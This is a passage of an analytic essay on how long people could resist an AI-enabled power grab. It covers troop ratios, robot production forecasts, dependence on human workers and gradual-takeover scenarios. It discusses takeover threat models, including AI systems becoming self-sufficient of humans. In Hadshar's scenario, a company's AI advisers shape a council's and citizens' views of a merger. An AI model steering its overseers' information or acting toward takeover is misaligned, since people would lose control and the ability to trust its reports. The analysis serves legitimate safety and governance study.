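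When Quinlivan was writing, the United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people, or 3.1 counting civilian staff. In occupied Germany after the Second World War, about 2.2 American constables per 1,000 civilians were enough to keep public order and suppress the black market. The United Nations had about the same ratio in Cambodia, where Quinlivan judged that it couldn't plausibly coerce or protect anybody outside the large towns. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab. Britain used about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in the early 1950s and in Northern Ireland, where it kept that level for more than 25 years.

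Applied to a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, the ratios give the following totals.

| Benchmark | Per 1,000 people | For 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's guess for a seizure | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary US policing | 2.3 | 780,000 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 6.8 million |

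Davidson's guess of 10,000 drones would be one for every 34,000 Americans. If all of them were in Washington, D.C., which has about 700,000 residents, there would be 14 per 1,000 residents, not far below the level in Northern Ireland. That would be a reasonable force for a capital, but the whole country would need between 78 and 680 times as many.

With a gap that large, drones in Washington would pose little threat to protesters in Chicago or Houston unless the human police and the National Guard also obeyed the new government. If they did obey, it would be because the machines intimidated them, and their loyalty would again be in doubt as soon as the intimidation wore off.

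Twenty per 1,000 inhabitants became a well-known rule of thumb, but the support for it is much weaker than its fame suggests. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and pointed out that the forces in them did not always succeed. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), he later used the ratio to conclude that stabilising 25 million Iraqis would take 500,000 foreign troops. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a historical study published by the US Army, says the standard rests on "some questionable assumptions".

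Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) provide the best test of the ratio in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*. They examined 41 campaigns against insurgents. Governments lost 16% of the campaigns in which they had more than 20 troops per 1,000 people in the area of fighting, and 62.5% of those in which they had fewer. Their statistical model gives a 50% chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 and 75% at 40. They therefore treat 20 as a minimum and think a government may need 40 or 50 to be confident of success.

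But they counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents merely failed to win militarily, and they acknowledge that other research groups, using different definitions, found no such relationship. They also found three governments that lost with more than 50 per 1,000, and they consider strategy and politics at least as important as numbers.

An alternative measure compares the government's forces with the number of insurgents. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 cases and found that governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. The two rules call for the same size of force when 0.2% of the population has taken up arms. In the United States, that would be 680,000 insurgents, and the ruler would need 6.8 million troops or machines. If only a tenth as many people fought, the ruler would need 680,000 under this measure. The force needed therefore depends heavily on how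 many people resist, and that number is hard to know in advance, partly because it depends on whether people think resistance is hopeless.

Insurgencies may also be the wrong comparison. Most of these ratios come from armed rebellions, many of them against foreign troops, while a new dictator might face strikes and marches in cities where the government already controls the courts and the payroll. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that the ratio varies with the government's strategy and with whether the campaign is at home or abroad. In campaigns abroad, governments that relied on coercion needed more troops than those that tried to win people over. A usurper with little support might have to rely on coercion.

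One robot might replace more than one soldier. Davidson and colleagues note that an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as the average American worker. If robots could do the same, 1.4 million of them could cover the hours of 6.8 million people. That estimate is probably too high, because deployed soldiers work longer hours than the average worker and robots need recharging and repairs. But good surveillance could let a smaller force go only where it was needed.

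Robots with enough spare parts wouldn't get tired, an advantage over human soldiers that would matter more the longer resistance lasted. Quinlivan calculated that keeping ten troops per 1,000 people in a single city of one million could require about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Soldiers need time to recover and retrain between tours, and if they go back too often, they leave the army. A protest movement that can't win in a month may hope to exhaust the other side in a year, but waiting would be a worse strategy against robots. The next section covers how fast factories could build a million or more of them.

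### How far had automation gone by late 2026?

No army was close to replacing its soldiers in December 2026, though the United States was trying to move faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) described it as the military's twelfth combatant command.

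Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set the timetable for the new command. The Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Vincent also reports that technical and structural problems have been making it harder for the military to adopt cheap drones in large numbers.

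Under the memo, the armed services were to receive instructions by 4 December on career fields for robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need more specialists in unmanned systems. Hegseth compared these systems to the English longbows that beat French armour at Agincourt, and the aim is to defeat expensive weapons with cheap ones. A drone that can destroy a tank might help frighten people in a capital, but it can't search a flat, guard a prisoner or run a checkpoint for a year. In 1995 Quinlivan saw no alternative to infantry for most of that work, and nothing in the plans for the new command suggests that this has changed.

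The rules also assume that people remain in charge. Existing Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without clearly defining the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved a draft in June that would define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

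People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), which makes it hard to say what share of any army is automated. Companies also set limits. In February 2026, Anthropic declined to let the military use its language models for fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the Defense Department (Villar, *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*).

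Police forces have used automation mainly for surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites BBC reports that the British government expanded the use of vans with live facial recognition in 2025. Iran installed street cameras that use AI to detect women without a hijab, and a surveillance system in the Moscow metro identified a man who had demonstrated alone in 2019. In all these cases, the system can pick someone out, but a human officer still has to stop, question or arrest them, and can choose not to. The officer's superiors may learn of this from the cameras, though, which makes quiet disobedience riskier even before robots can make arrests.

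A group that seized power in the United States at the end of 2026 would therefore need human soldiers and police for nearly everything. On this evidence, automation would barely have shortened the resistance window. That could change quickly if AI sped up robotics, but a country would also have to buy the machines, write rules for them and train people to use them.

### Machines that refuse

Developers can also train machines to refuse, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. Davidson thinks a careful country could have an army more resistant to coups than today's. American soldiers are strongly committed to democracy, but some might support a coup if the government seemed corrupt and failing. AI developers aren't limited by human psychology, so they could in principle build systems that would refuse to support a coup in a much wider range of circumstances. Such an army would keep resistance possible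 by refusing to carry out the ruler's orders.

The obvious objection to building machines that refuse illegal orders is that generals won't want them. Wiblin put it to Davidson that an army can't have its machines pausing to consider constitutional law in the middle of a war. Davidson and colleagues say that today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law, and that people may be reluctant to trust machines with legal judgements. Davidson told Wiblin that human soldiers fight effectively and would still refuse to storm the White House, so there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't do the same. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't show that a country rushing to deploy military AI would take the time to build it that way.

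Some lawyers want to make refusal a general requirement. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to build AI agents that refuse unlawful instructions by design, unlike "AI henchmen" that serve their masters regardless. The paper warns that developers can't write such a rule into a system as they would into ordinary software, because modern AI learns its behaviour from training rather than following fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many existing laws, written for people, depend on ideas such as intent that are hard to apply to a machine.

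How long resistance remained possible would depend most on which law the machines followed. On the day of a coup, this may be clear. But an executive coup often proceeds through courts and legislatures that the ruler has already captured, and Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. An automated army that followed whatever law was in force would resist the coup while it was illegal, then help the ruler enforce the new laws. One that followed the old constitution would keep refusing to help the ruler, but it could also block legitimate reform. Davidson suggests that such systems might accept fundamental changes if a very wide group of people agreed to them, and Wiblin gave the example of 90% of citizens.

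Rulers could also try to change the machines. Wiblin observed that it would be an unacceptable weakness if the company that built such an army could still alter its values. The Senate's proposed manual controls carry a similar risk. They would let a conscientious operator stop a robot from firing, but they might also let an unscrupulous one overrule a robot that had refused to fire.

Some people would rather keep humans involved than rely on well-behaved machines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants Congress to require a human in the loop for certain military decisions. According to The Decoder, Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". An army with both safeguards would be harder to misuse than an army with only one, because a ruler would need both the machines and their operators to comply.

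### Can a regime find its opponents?

Anastasopoulos and Lian raise a different objection, about policing. They argue that AI is bad at identifying who is planning resistance, which a ruler must do to stop it before it reaches the streets. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for arrest. If the threshold is low, the regime arrests many innocent people and makes enemies of them, but if it is high, the regime misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

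Active dissidents are hard to identify because they are so rare. In a city of one million people where one in 10,000 is a threat, a system that correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else will catch 99 of the 100 threats. It will also wrongly flag about 10,000 of the other 999,900 people, so only about one in a hundred people on the list is a real opponent. The police would need a great many officers to investigate everyone on the list, but arresting them all would anger 10,000 families.

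China's experience during the pandemic suggests that such anger can matter. The authorities gave people a coloured health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Public resentment of the pandemic controls grew until protests broke out in several cities that November, and within weeks the government dropped many of the restrictions. The regime was hardly defeated, and it detained or pressured some of the protesters, but its technology had not prevented the protests.

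Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", even with better AI. They expect that dissidents will stay rare, that people will change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials will keep giving it whatever numbers please their superiors.

A regime may not need a perfect test to identify its opponents. Suppose a test that is 99% accurate produces 10,000 false alarms. If the regime ran a second test on everyone flagged, and that test was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would be left with about 100 false alarms and 98 real opponents. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, because both tests might flag someone who has dissident friends but no dissident opinions. Even so, a second test could greatly reduce false alarms. A shortage of human analysts currently limits how many cases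 a regime can examine closely, and AI that could investigate each case at length might ease that limit.

The objection also has little bearing on crowds, since a ruler doesn't need predictions to find 100,000 people in a square. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals. Their account of Iran also fits the refusal argument fairly well, because in it the cameras did not prevent the protests and the regime survived because people were willing to kill for it. A ruler with obedient machines and poor surveillance might repeatedly fail to foresee protests and still defeat every one.

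False alarms could still prolong resistance indirectly. Much of surveillance's power comes from people's belief that the state sees everything, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "panopticon bluff". When people see the system make obvious mistakes, they may become less afraid, and a population that had given up on resistance may try it.

Today, angry people can march, and a ruler can't be sure that troops will fire on them. If automated soldiers and police removed that doubt, 10,000 families with a grievance would have one strong form of resistance left, which is refusing to work. A ruler could safely ignore them only once the economy no longer needed their labour.

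## How long would new rulers still depend on human workers?

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that plotters who had automated only the army would still face a country at a standstill unless AI and robots could also do the jobs of everyone who refused to work.

Robots can guard a power station without knowing how to run it. If the operators stay at home, the rulers can arrest them, but the control room will still be empty. Threats may work better. Wiblin suggested in the same interview that people who think resistance is futile have a reason to carry on working, and frightened operators might keep the station running for years. But they can also take three days to find a fault they could have found in an hour, and a guard who knows nothing about turbines will struggle to tell that the delay is deliberate.

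### Work that a government can't do without

Noncooperation by officials would probably lose its effect first. People who assess taxes, pay pensions and issue permits mostly work at computers, so AI could replace them without robots, though it may not be ready to do so yet. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls current AI agents "endearingly clumsy" and compares watching one run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Running a tax office would be much harder, particularly if the officials had left without handing over the passwords.

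Electricity, food and transport depend on people working in particular places. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how soon machines could take over such work. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee mentions miners, loggers and the people who climb telephone poles to replace cables. A machine might do 99% of one of these jobs, but a person still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

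Lee's examples from transport suggest that the last steps of automation can be slow. Waymo has working self-driving technology, but he expects it to need years of expansion before most taxis are driverless. He also visited Starship, whose robots are little more than boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. The robots seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

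Repair may be harder still, because each fault is slightly different and many are hard to reach. The robots would also need repairs. Lee imagines one that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. An economy full of such robots would need either many human mechanics or other robots capable of fixing them.

A strike by chip workers would take longer to hurt the rulers, since the chips already in data centres would keep running. But those chips would eventually need replacing, and many of the experts work in Taiwan, where a new government in Washington could neither arrest nor replace them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which settings a specific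 machine needs.

The rulers would have to automate nearly all of this work at the same time. A government that had automated its power stations but not its food deliveries would still have to negotiate with lorry drivers.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Lee give the most direct published estimates of when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI and robots could run and repair the economy they depend on without human labour. They ask when AI systems could survive the death of every human and keep growing their population. To do this, the machines would have to run power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips and repair whatever broke.

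Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree largely about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough "brains", as she believes self-driving cars did. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots a year. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from adequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

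Cotra has two replies to Lee's argument about the chip experts. Companies could train AI on the experts' specialised knowledge, since automating bottlenecks in chip production would be profitable. AI might also become able to learn a new task from textbooks and trial and error, even if it did the task badly at first. Lee isn't sure automation would be that profitable, because he doubts that a chip factory would run much faster without its staff. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more factories than the industry can currently build and staff.

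Cotra also considers a route that wouldn't need many robots. Highly intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

Neither forecast directly measures how long resistance could remain possible. The test is stricter than a ruler would need, because a ruler could keep some human workers, buy ore and chips from abroad and accept an economy that didn't grow. But it is too easy in one respect, because human rulers, their families and whatever population they want to govern need food, and AI systems don't. Both forecasts also start from the time of the debate, so if Cotra is right and somebody seizes power eight years from now, the remaining dependence might last only two years.

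Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects things to go much faster once superintelligence exists. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, he described how superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months. The systems would convert car factories to make robots and, at first, pay millions of people to build things in special economic zones. Many of these workers could be unskilled, because an AI watching through their phones would tell them where each part went.

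Kokotajlo counts his months from the arrival of superintelligence, not from the seizure of power. His median forecast at the time put that arrival in 2029, and a group that staged a coup earlier would have to wait for superintelligence. He also accepted that producing enough robots would be more of a bottleneck than learning to control them. He argues that robots can do the work because the laws of physics allow it, which is hard to dispute but gives little indication of how soon they will.

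### How many robots are there?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022. The last column extends each trend by a year.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production | 2026 if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 64,000 |
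| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 190,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | 620,000 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 40 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 21 million |

Most of the robots in these large totals would be little help to a ruler facing a strike, since most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and customers mainly buy them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore doubt that production will keep doubling every six months. If it did so until 2031, the world would make about 75 million humanoids that year, but doubling production is far easier from a few hundred than from a few million.

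Factories are more automated than most workplaces, but they still need people. An analyst at the research firm Gartner expects the first car plant staffed only by robots to open by the end of the decade, according to CarExpert's *Car factory with only robots building cars could open by 2030*.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

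These limits come from the time needed to build factories and the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting an existing American car plant might take six to ten months. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and the world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

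These forecasts assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. With superintelligent managers or a large robot workforce, production could grow faster. But the forecasts also cover the whole world, and a group that had seized only the United States would have to build in a country where factories take longer to complete. Chinese manufacturers have been rapidly expanding their supply of reducers, so the group might have to buy parts for the robots that would replace its workers from a rival government.

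The new rulers would also need workers to build the robot factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These workers would be making the machines that ended everyone else's power to strike, so resistance would remain possible for longer if they refused. But a government could afford to pay even 160,000 workers extremely well.

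### A billion robots

The writer Benjamin Todd reaches much larger numbers in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starting from the weight of the world's cars. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A robot weighs about 80 kg, so if converted factories were half as efficient at making robots, they could produce roughly 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

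Todd expects a much slower expansion without the car factories. Production of about 10,000 robots a year would have to double 17 times to reach a billion. At Tesla-like growth of one doubling a year, that would take 17 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the process two to ten times as fast as anything in the past.

Weight is a crude guide, because a robot has many more joints and motors than a car. The world would run out of reducers long before it ran out of steel, according to Denain and Rivière's figures. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* pointed out that a car running 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would cover about a million miles in three years and wear out two engines and three transmissions. Todd had allowed a third of a robot's purchase price each year for maintenance. If robots working around the clock need far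 more than that, a large robot workforce would still require many human repair workers.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that a wartime effort run entirely by humans could increase robot production tenfold each year, reaching a billion a year after five years. With superintelligence in charge, he thought it would take about one year. He called these "wild guesses", and his own comparison with the Second World War only partly supports the first. He thought combat aircraft production had risen tenfold in one or two years and then slowed to about one doubling a year. Denain and Rivière's figures for American fighter planes are also below tenfold, at 2.8 times a year. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 11 years.

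Todd's figure of a billion robots is an estimate of world demand in a future where robots are cheap and can do most physical jobs. A government would need fewer than that to break a strike.

### How fast could a robot economy double?

The number of robots may matter less than whether they can make more of themselves. Once they can, their number grows exponentially, and a small difference in doubling time has a large effect. Going from one million robots to 32 million takes five doublings, which would take five years if the number doubled every year and 15 years if it doubled every three years, the average Denain and Rivière give for robot production today.

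*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes such an economy. In the ending where companies race ahead, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, with AI as the central planner. Enormous salaries attract displaced workers, whom the AI directs through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity has gone into building more factories. People realise in 2029 that they are obsolete.

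*AI 2027* puts the zones' doubling time at about a year if they had to make everything themselves, and shorter because they can trade with the ordinary economy. It reasons partly from modern car factories, which produce their own weight in cars in less than a year, that a robot economy run by superintelligence might copy itself in a similar time. The comparison is weak because much of a car's weight comes from parts made in other factories, and cars can't build a car factory. The scenario also cites the human economy, which doubles about every 20 years, and some plants and insects, which double in weeks.

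Kokotajlo also appealed to biology when he told Rodriguez that a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks, as grass does, or even every few hours, as algae do. He offered these as upper bounds on the speed and didn't expect growth to start that fast.

Binder's estimate has a firmer basis because it includes the suppliers. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment it owned. He then adds robots and chips to the goods the economy produces, and uses a method from John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The American economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories are no use without workers.

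But that one-year doubling time describes an economy in which machines have already replaced all human labour. How long it takes to get there would matter more to a new ruler. Binder also modelled this transition, starting when AI can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. In that model, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in two more. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

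Binder doesn't assume superintelligence or any new technology, so his result is more cautious than Kokotajlo's. But he assumes that the first human-level AI can also operate robots well, and Lee would probably object that this skips the hardest part. The model also depends on investors and builders cooperating, and after a coup they might be on strike, abroad, or too frightened to invest.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the industrial explosion, which Davidson and Hadshar had written about in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human labour, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally manufacturers build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week.

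In the first phase, rulers could grow richer quickly while still depending on human workers. Binder expects more people to work in factories for a while, because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. If he is right, a strike in the early years of the boom could do more damage than one today, which would make those years a bad time to seize power.

The estimates are easier to compare with their starting points beside them.

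| Source | What has to happen | Time | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Lee: Cotra | AI could survive and grow without any humans | More likely than not within 10 years | The debate |
| Cotra and Lee: Lee | The same | Median 50 years; 10–20% chance of never | The debate |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez | AI systems create a robot economy | Months | Superintelligence |
| Todd | Converted car factories make a billion robots a year | Perhaps under 5 years | Robots can do many physical jobs |
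| *AI 2027* | New zones make a million robots a month | About six months | The zones' creation in 2028 |
| Binder | Electricity generation doubles | About 4 years | AI can do human cognitive work |
| Denain and Rivière | The world makes 5–10 million humanoids a year | About 3 years | A surge in demand at the end of 2027 |

None of these times begins with a coup, so how much of each would remain depends on when the group takes power.

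A company might finish its industrial expansion before seizing power. Davidson describes a firm that spends a prolonged period building up manufacturing, energy and robotics, perhaps with public support because the buildup is so good for economic growth. He thinks the firm could then switch its factories to weapons "within a few months", and that the threat of switching might be enough to seize power. If machines also ran the firm's mines, power plants and repair shops, a general strike a week after the takeover might have little effect on it. A president who had an automated army but still relied on human workers to run the economy would be far more vulnerable to a strike.

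### Needing only a few people

Strikes could become ineffective long before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the world's AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to track that number as it falls, because a takeover becomes much easier to imagine once the number reaches thousands or hundreds. A small group of willing or coerced people might then be enough to keep the systems running.

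Cotra and Lee agree that something like this could happen long before full automation. Lee can imagine a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he doubts that people would put up with it. He also doubts that thousands of people would be enough, because the work is so spread out. If a country needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He isn't sure whether the number needed would be millions or hundreds of millions.

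The workers' power also depends on how easily other people could do their jobs. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, people replaced by machines elsewhere could do it. He uses this to argue that leftover tasks wouldn't slow growth much, but it also means strikers would have less leverage. Suppose a country once employed 100 million people and now needs only five million of them. If those five million walk out, the rulers can recruit from the other 95 million, many of whom may badly need the money.

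Skilled workers have had some protection from being replaced, because it takes years to train a new electrician. The phone coaching Kokotajlo describes would weaken that protection. If AI can talk an untrained recruit through a repair, the rulers don't need the electrician and may not need robots either. Strikers would then lose their leverage years before machines could do the whole job, because other people could replace them. Coaching would work less well in a chip factory, where Lee thinks much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads.

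Rulers can also pay essential workers to stay. In *AI 2027*, people keep doing essential work throughout 2028, after their last plausible chance of keeping control has passed in December 2027. They could stop the factories by going home, but they stay because the salaries are enormous and the AI seems trustworthy. That story concerns a takeover by AI itself, but human rulers could also use high pay to keep at least the workers they needed most.

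A small workforce weakens resistance only up to a point. A few thousand specialists who all know each other may find it easier to organise than five million strangers. If the rulers pay them extravagantly, they also have something to bargain with and might demand a share of power. The general public would therefore probably lose its leverage first, while a well-paid minority would keep some for longer but have less reason to use it on anyone else's behalf.

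Even a deliberately slow transition could leave most people without work that rulers depend on. In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Yet in that scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In a country of 340 million, that would be about 27 million people. Many of them might be doing jobs that others prefer a human to do, such as looking after children, and a ruler could survive a strike by those workers.

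### Fast AI and slow organisations

Two assessments from late 2026 seem to conflict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the technology can do. Todd's October 2026 review, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasts of AI progress had been too slow.

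Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI could be transformative. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that even electricity and the internet are "normal" in their sense. The comparison matters here because power companies and food distributors have to reorganise before they can do without their staff. It also fits Lee's experience with delivery robots, which worked well but spread slowly.

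*The missing quadrant* announces a new research organisation and sets out its founders' worldview, but it doesn't measure how fast anyone is automating physical work. It is also about society in general, where firms can take their time and workers can object. A dictator could remove some of the delay by ignoring planning rules and ordering companies to buy robots. But manufacturers would still have to make the reducers robots need, and new systems would still have to learn the quirks of old substations. The staff who know those quirks would have strong reasons not to help.

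Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair reason to dismiss such delays when predicting whether an industrial explosion will eventually happen. It doesn't apply to coups, because those few years could be all the time people have to reverse one.

Todd's review should make us less confident in forecasts that AI's cognitive abilities will improve slowly. For example, models reached 94% on a mathematics benchmark by September 2026, when Todd had predicted 32% for the end of the year, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than expert forecasters had expected. If Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains, this is evidence for her side of the debate. However, Lee's forecast rests on the claim that physical things take longer than software, and a model that excels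 at mathematics is no evidence against that. Falling repair costs or a rapid increase in the number of useful humanoids would be evidence against it, and Lee said that either would change his mind.

Both assessments could easily be right. In that case, AI would be able to plan a coup, hack an army's systems and replace the tax office sooner than most people expected, but power lines and food depots would still need human workers for years.

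## Does a gradual takeover leave more time to resist?

A group that seized power suddenly would have to hold on to it until machines could replace the country's workers, with everyone knowing what it had done. An elected president who removed the checks on the office one at a time could spend those years governing more or less lawfully while companies built the machines. A gradual takeover takes longer, but the extra time helps the public only if people act while they still have some power over the outcome.

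### The slow way through the constitution

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how this route could quickly give an American president full control of the military, because it would take major changes to the Constitution. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and approval by three quarters of the states. Only about a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years.

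Suppose the president's party holds 50 of the 100 Senate seats, including 17 of the 34 up for election. It would have to win all 34 to reach the 67 votes it needs for the amendment. If it gained nine seats in each election, which would be a very good result, it would pass 67 at the second. Even then, 13 states could still block the amendment.

Most of this delay comes from having to win the majorities, and the procedure can be quick once they exist. In 1971 the states took little more than three months to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. AI could therefore shorten the delay by making one party extremely good at politics. Davidson imagines a faction testing its adverts within hours and offering each member of Congress tailored arguments, campaign money and new jobs for their district. But he doubts that AI's power to persuade would be unlimited, and he accepts that people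 may keep trusting sources they have known for years.

The slow constitutional amendment process protects people mainly against a president who follows the rules, and Davidson describes two ways around it. The president could pressure the courts into accepting a new legislative body of doubtful legality, as happened in Venezuela, or use a carelessly automated army for a military coup, as described earlier. The president might even leak an advanced AI model to China to justify emergency powers.

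There is some evidence that an American president can move to centralise power quickly without a constitutional amendment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, compared the United States under Donald Trump with Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Türkiye. It found that the Trump administration had sought to centralise power faster than the other governments. Its methods included asserting control within the executive branch and using federal funding to pressure civil society, neither of which requires a supermajority. The speed of these attempts doesn't show how hard the measures would be to undo.

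### Six years without a coup

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which nobody stages a visible coup. The scenario begins in 2029, when a fictional company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals, including some in China, are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

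By 2032, most federal tax revenue comes from AI companies, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor. The combined company would have 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Many citizens ask their own AI advisers, which tell them the merger is good for the country.

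By 2035, the US economy has tripled. Executives at the two companies control nearly all the information that reaches the public and the rest of the council, so they don't need to seize the council openly, although they could.

The story spans six years, but it is hard to say when people lost the ability to reverse the takeover. It may have been in 2029, when the council came to rely on one company's systems. It could also have been in 2032, when a president could still propose blocking the merger but couldn't get it done, or as late as 2035. Depending on which date is right, people had almost no time, about three years, or about six years after the council was created. The resistance window is even harder to measure, because it starts with a seizure and the story has no obvious one.

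This scenario is not a forecast. 80,000 Hours calls it "very stylised", and Hadshar invented the companies and chose the dates. The same profile lists reasons why power might stay distributed. For example, AI might never become that capable, or leaders might not dare to use it for a power grab in case it turned on them. The pace is also fast. If the economy tripled between 2029 and 2035, it grew by about 20% a year. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that such processes are gradual only compared with the usual stories of sudden takeover.

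### Elections that no longer decide anything

Hadshar defended this view in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. Qureshi asked whether democracy would have to collapse before a few wealthy people could control the world. Hadshar thought it would have to collapse "in spirit" but "not necessarily in form".

She doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. In her example, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates using AI from big technology companies, and the AI favours politicians the companies like. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers them the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

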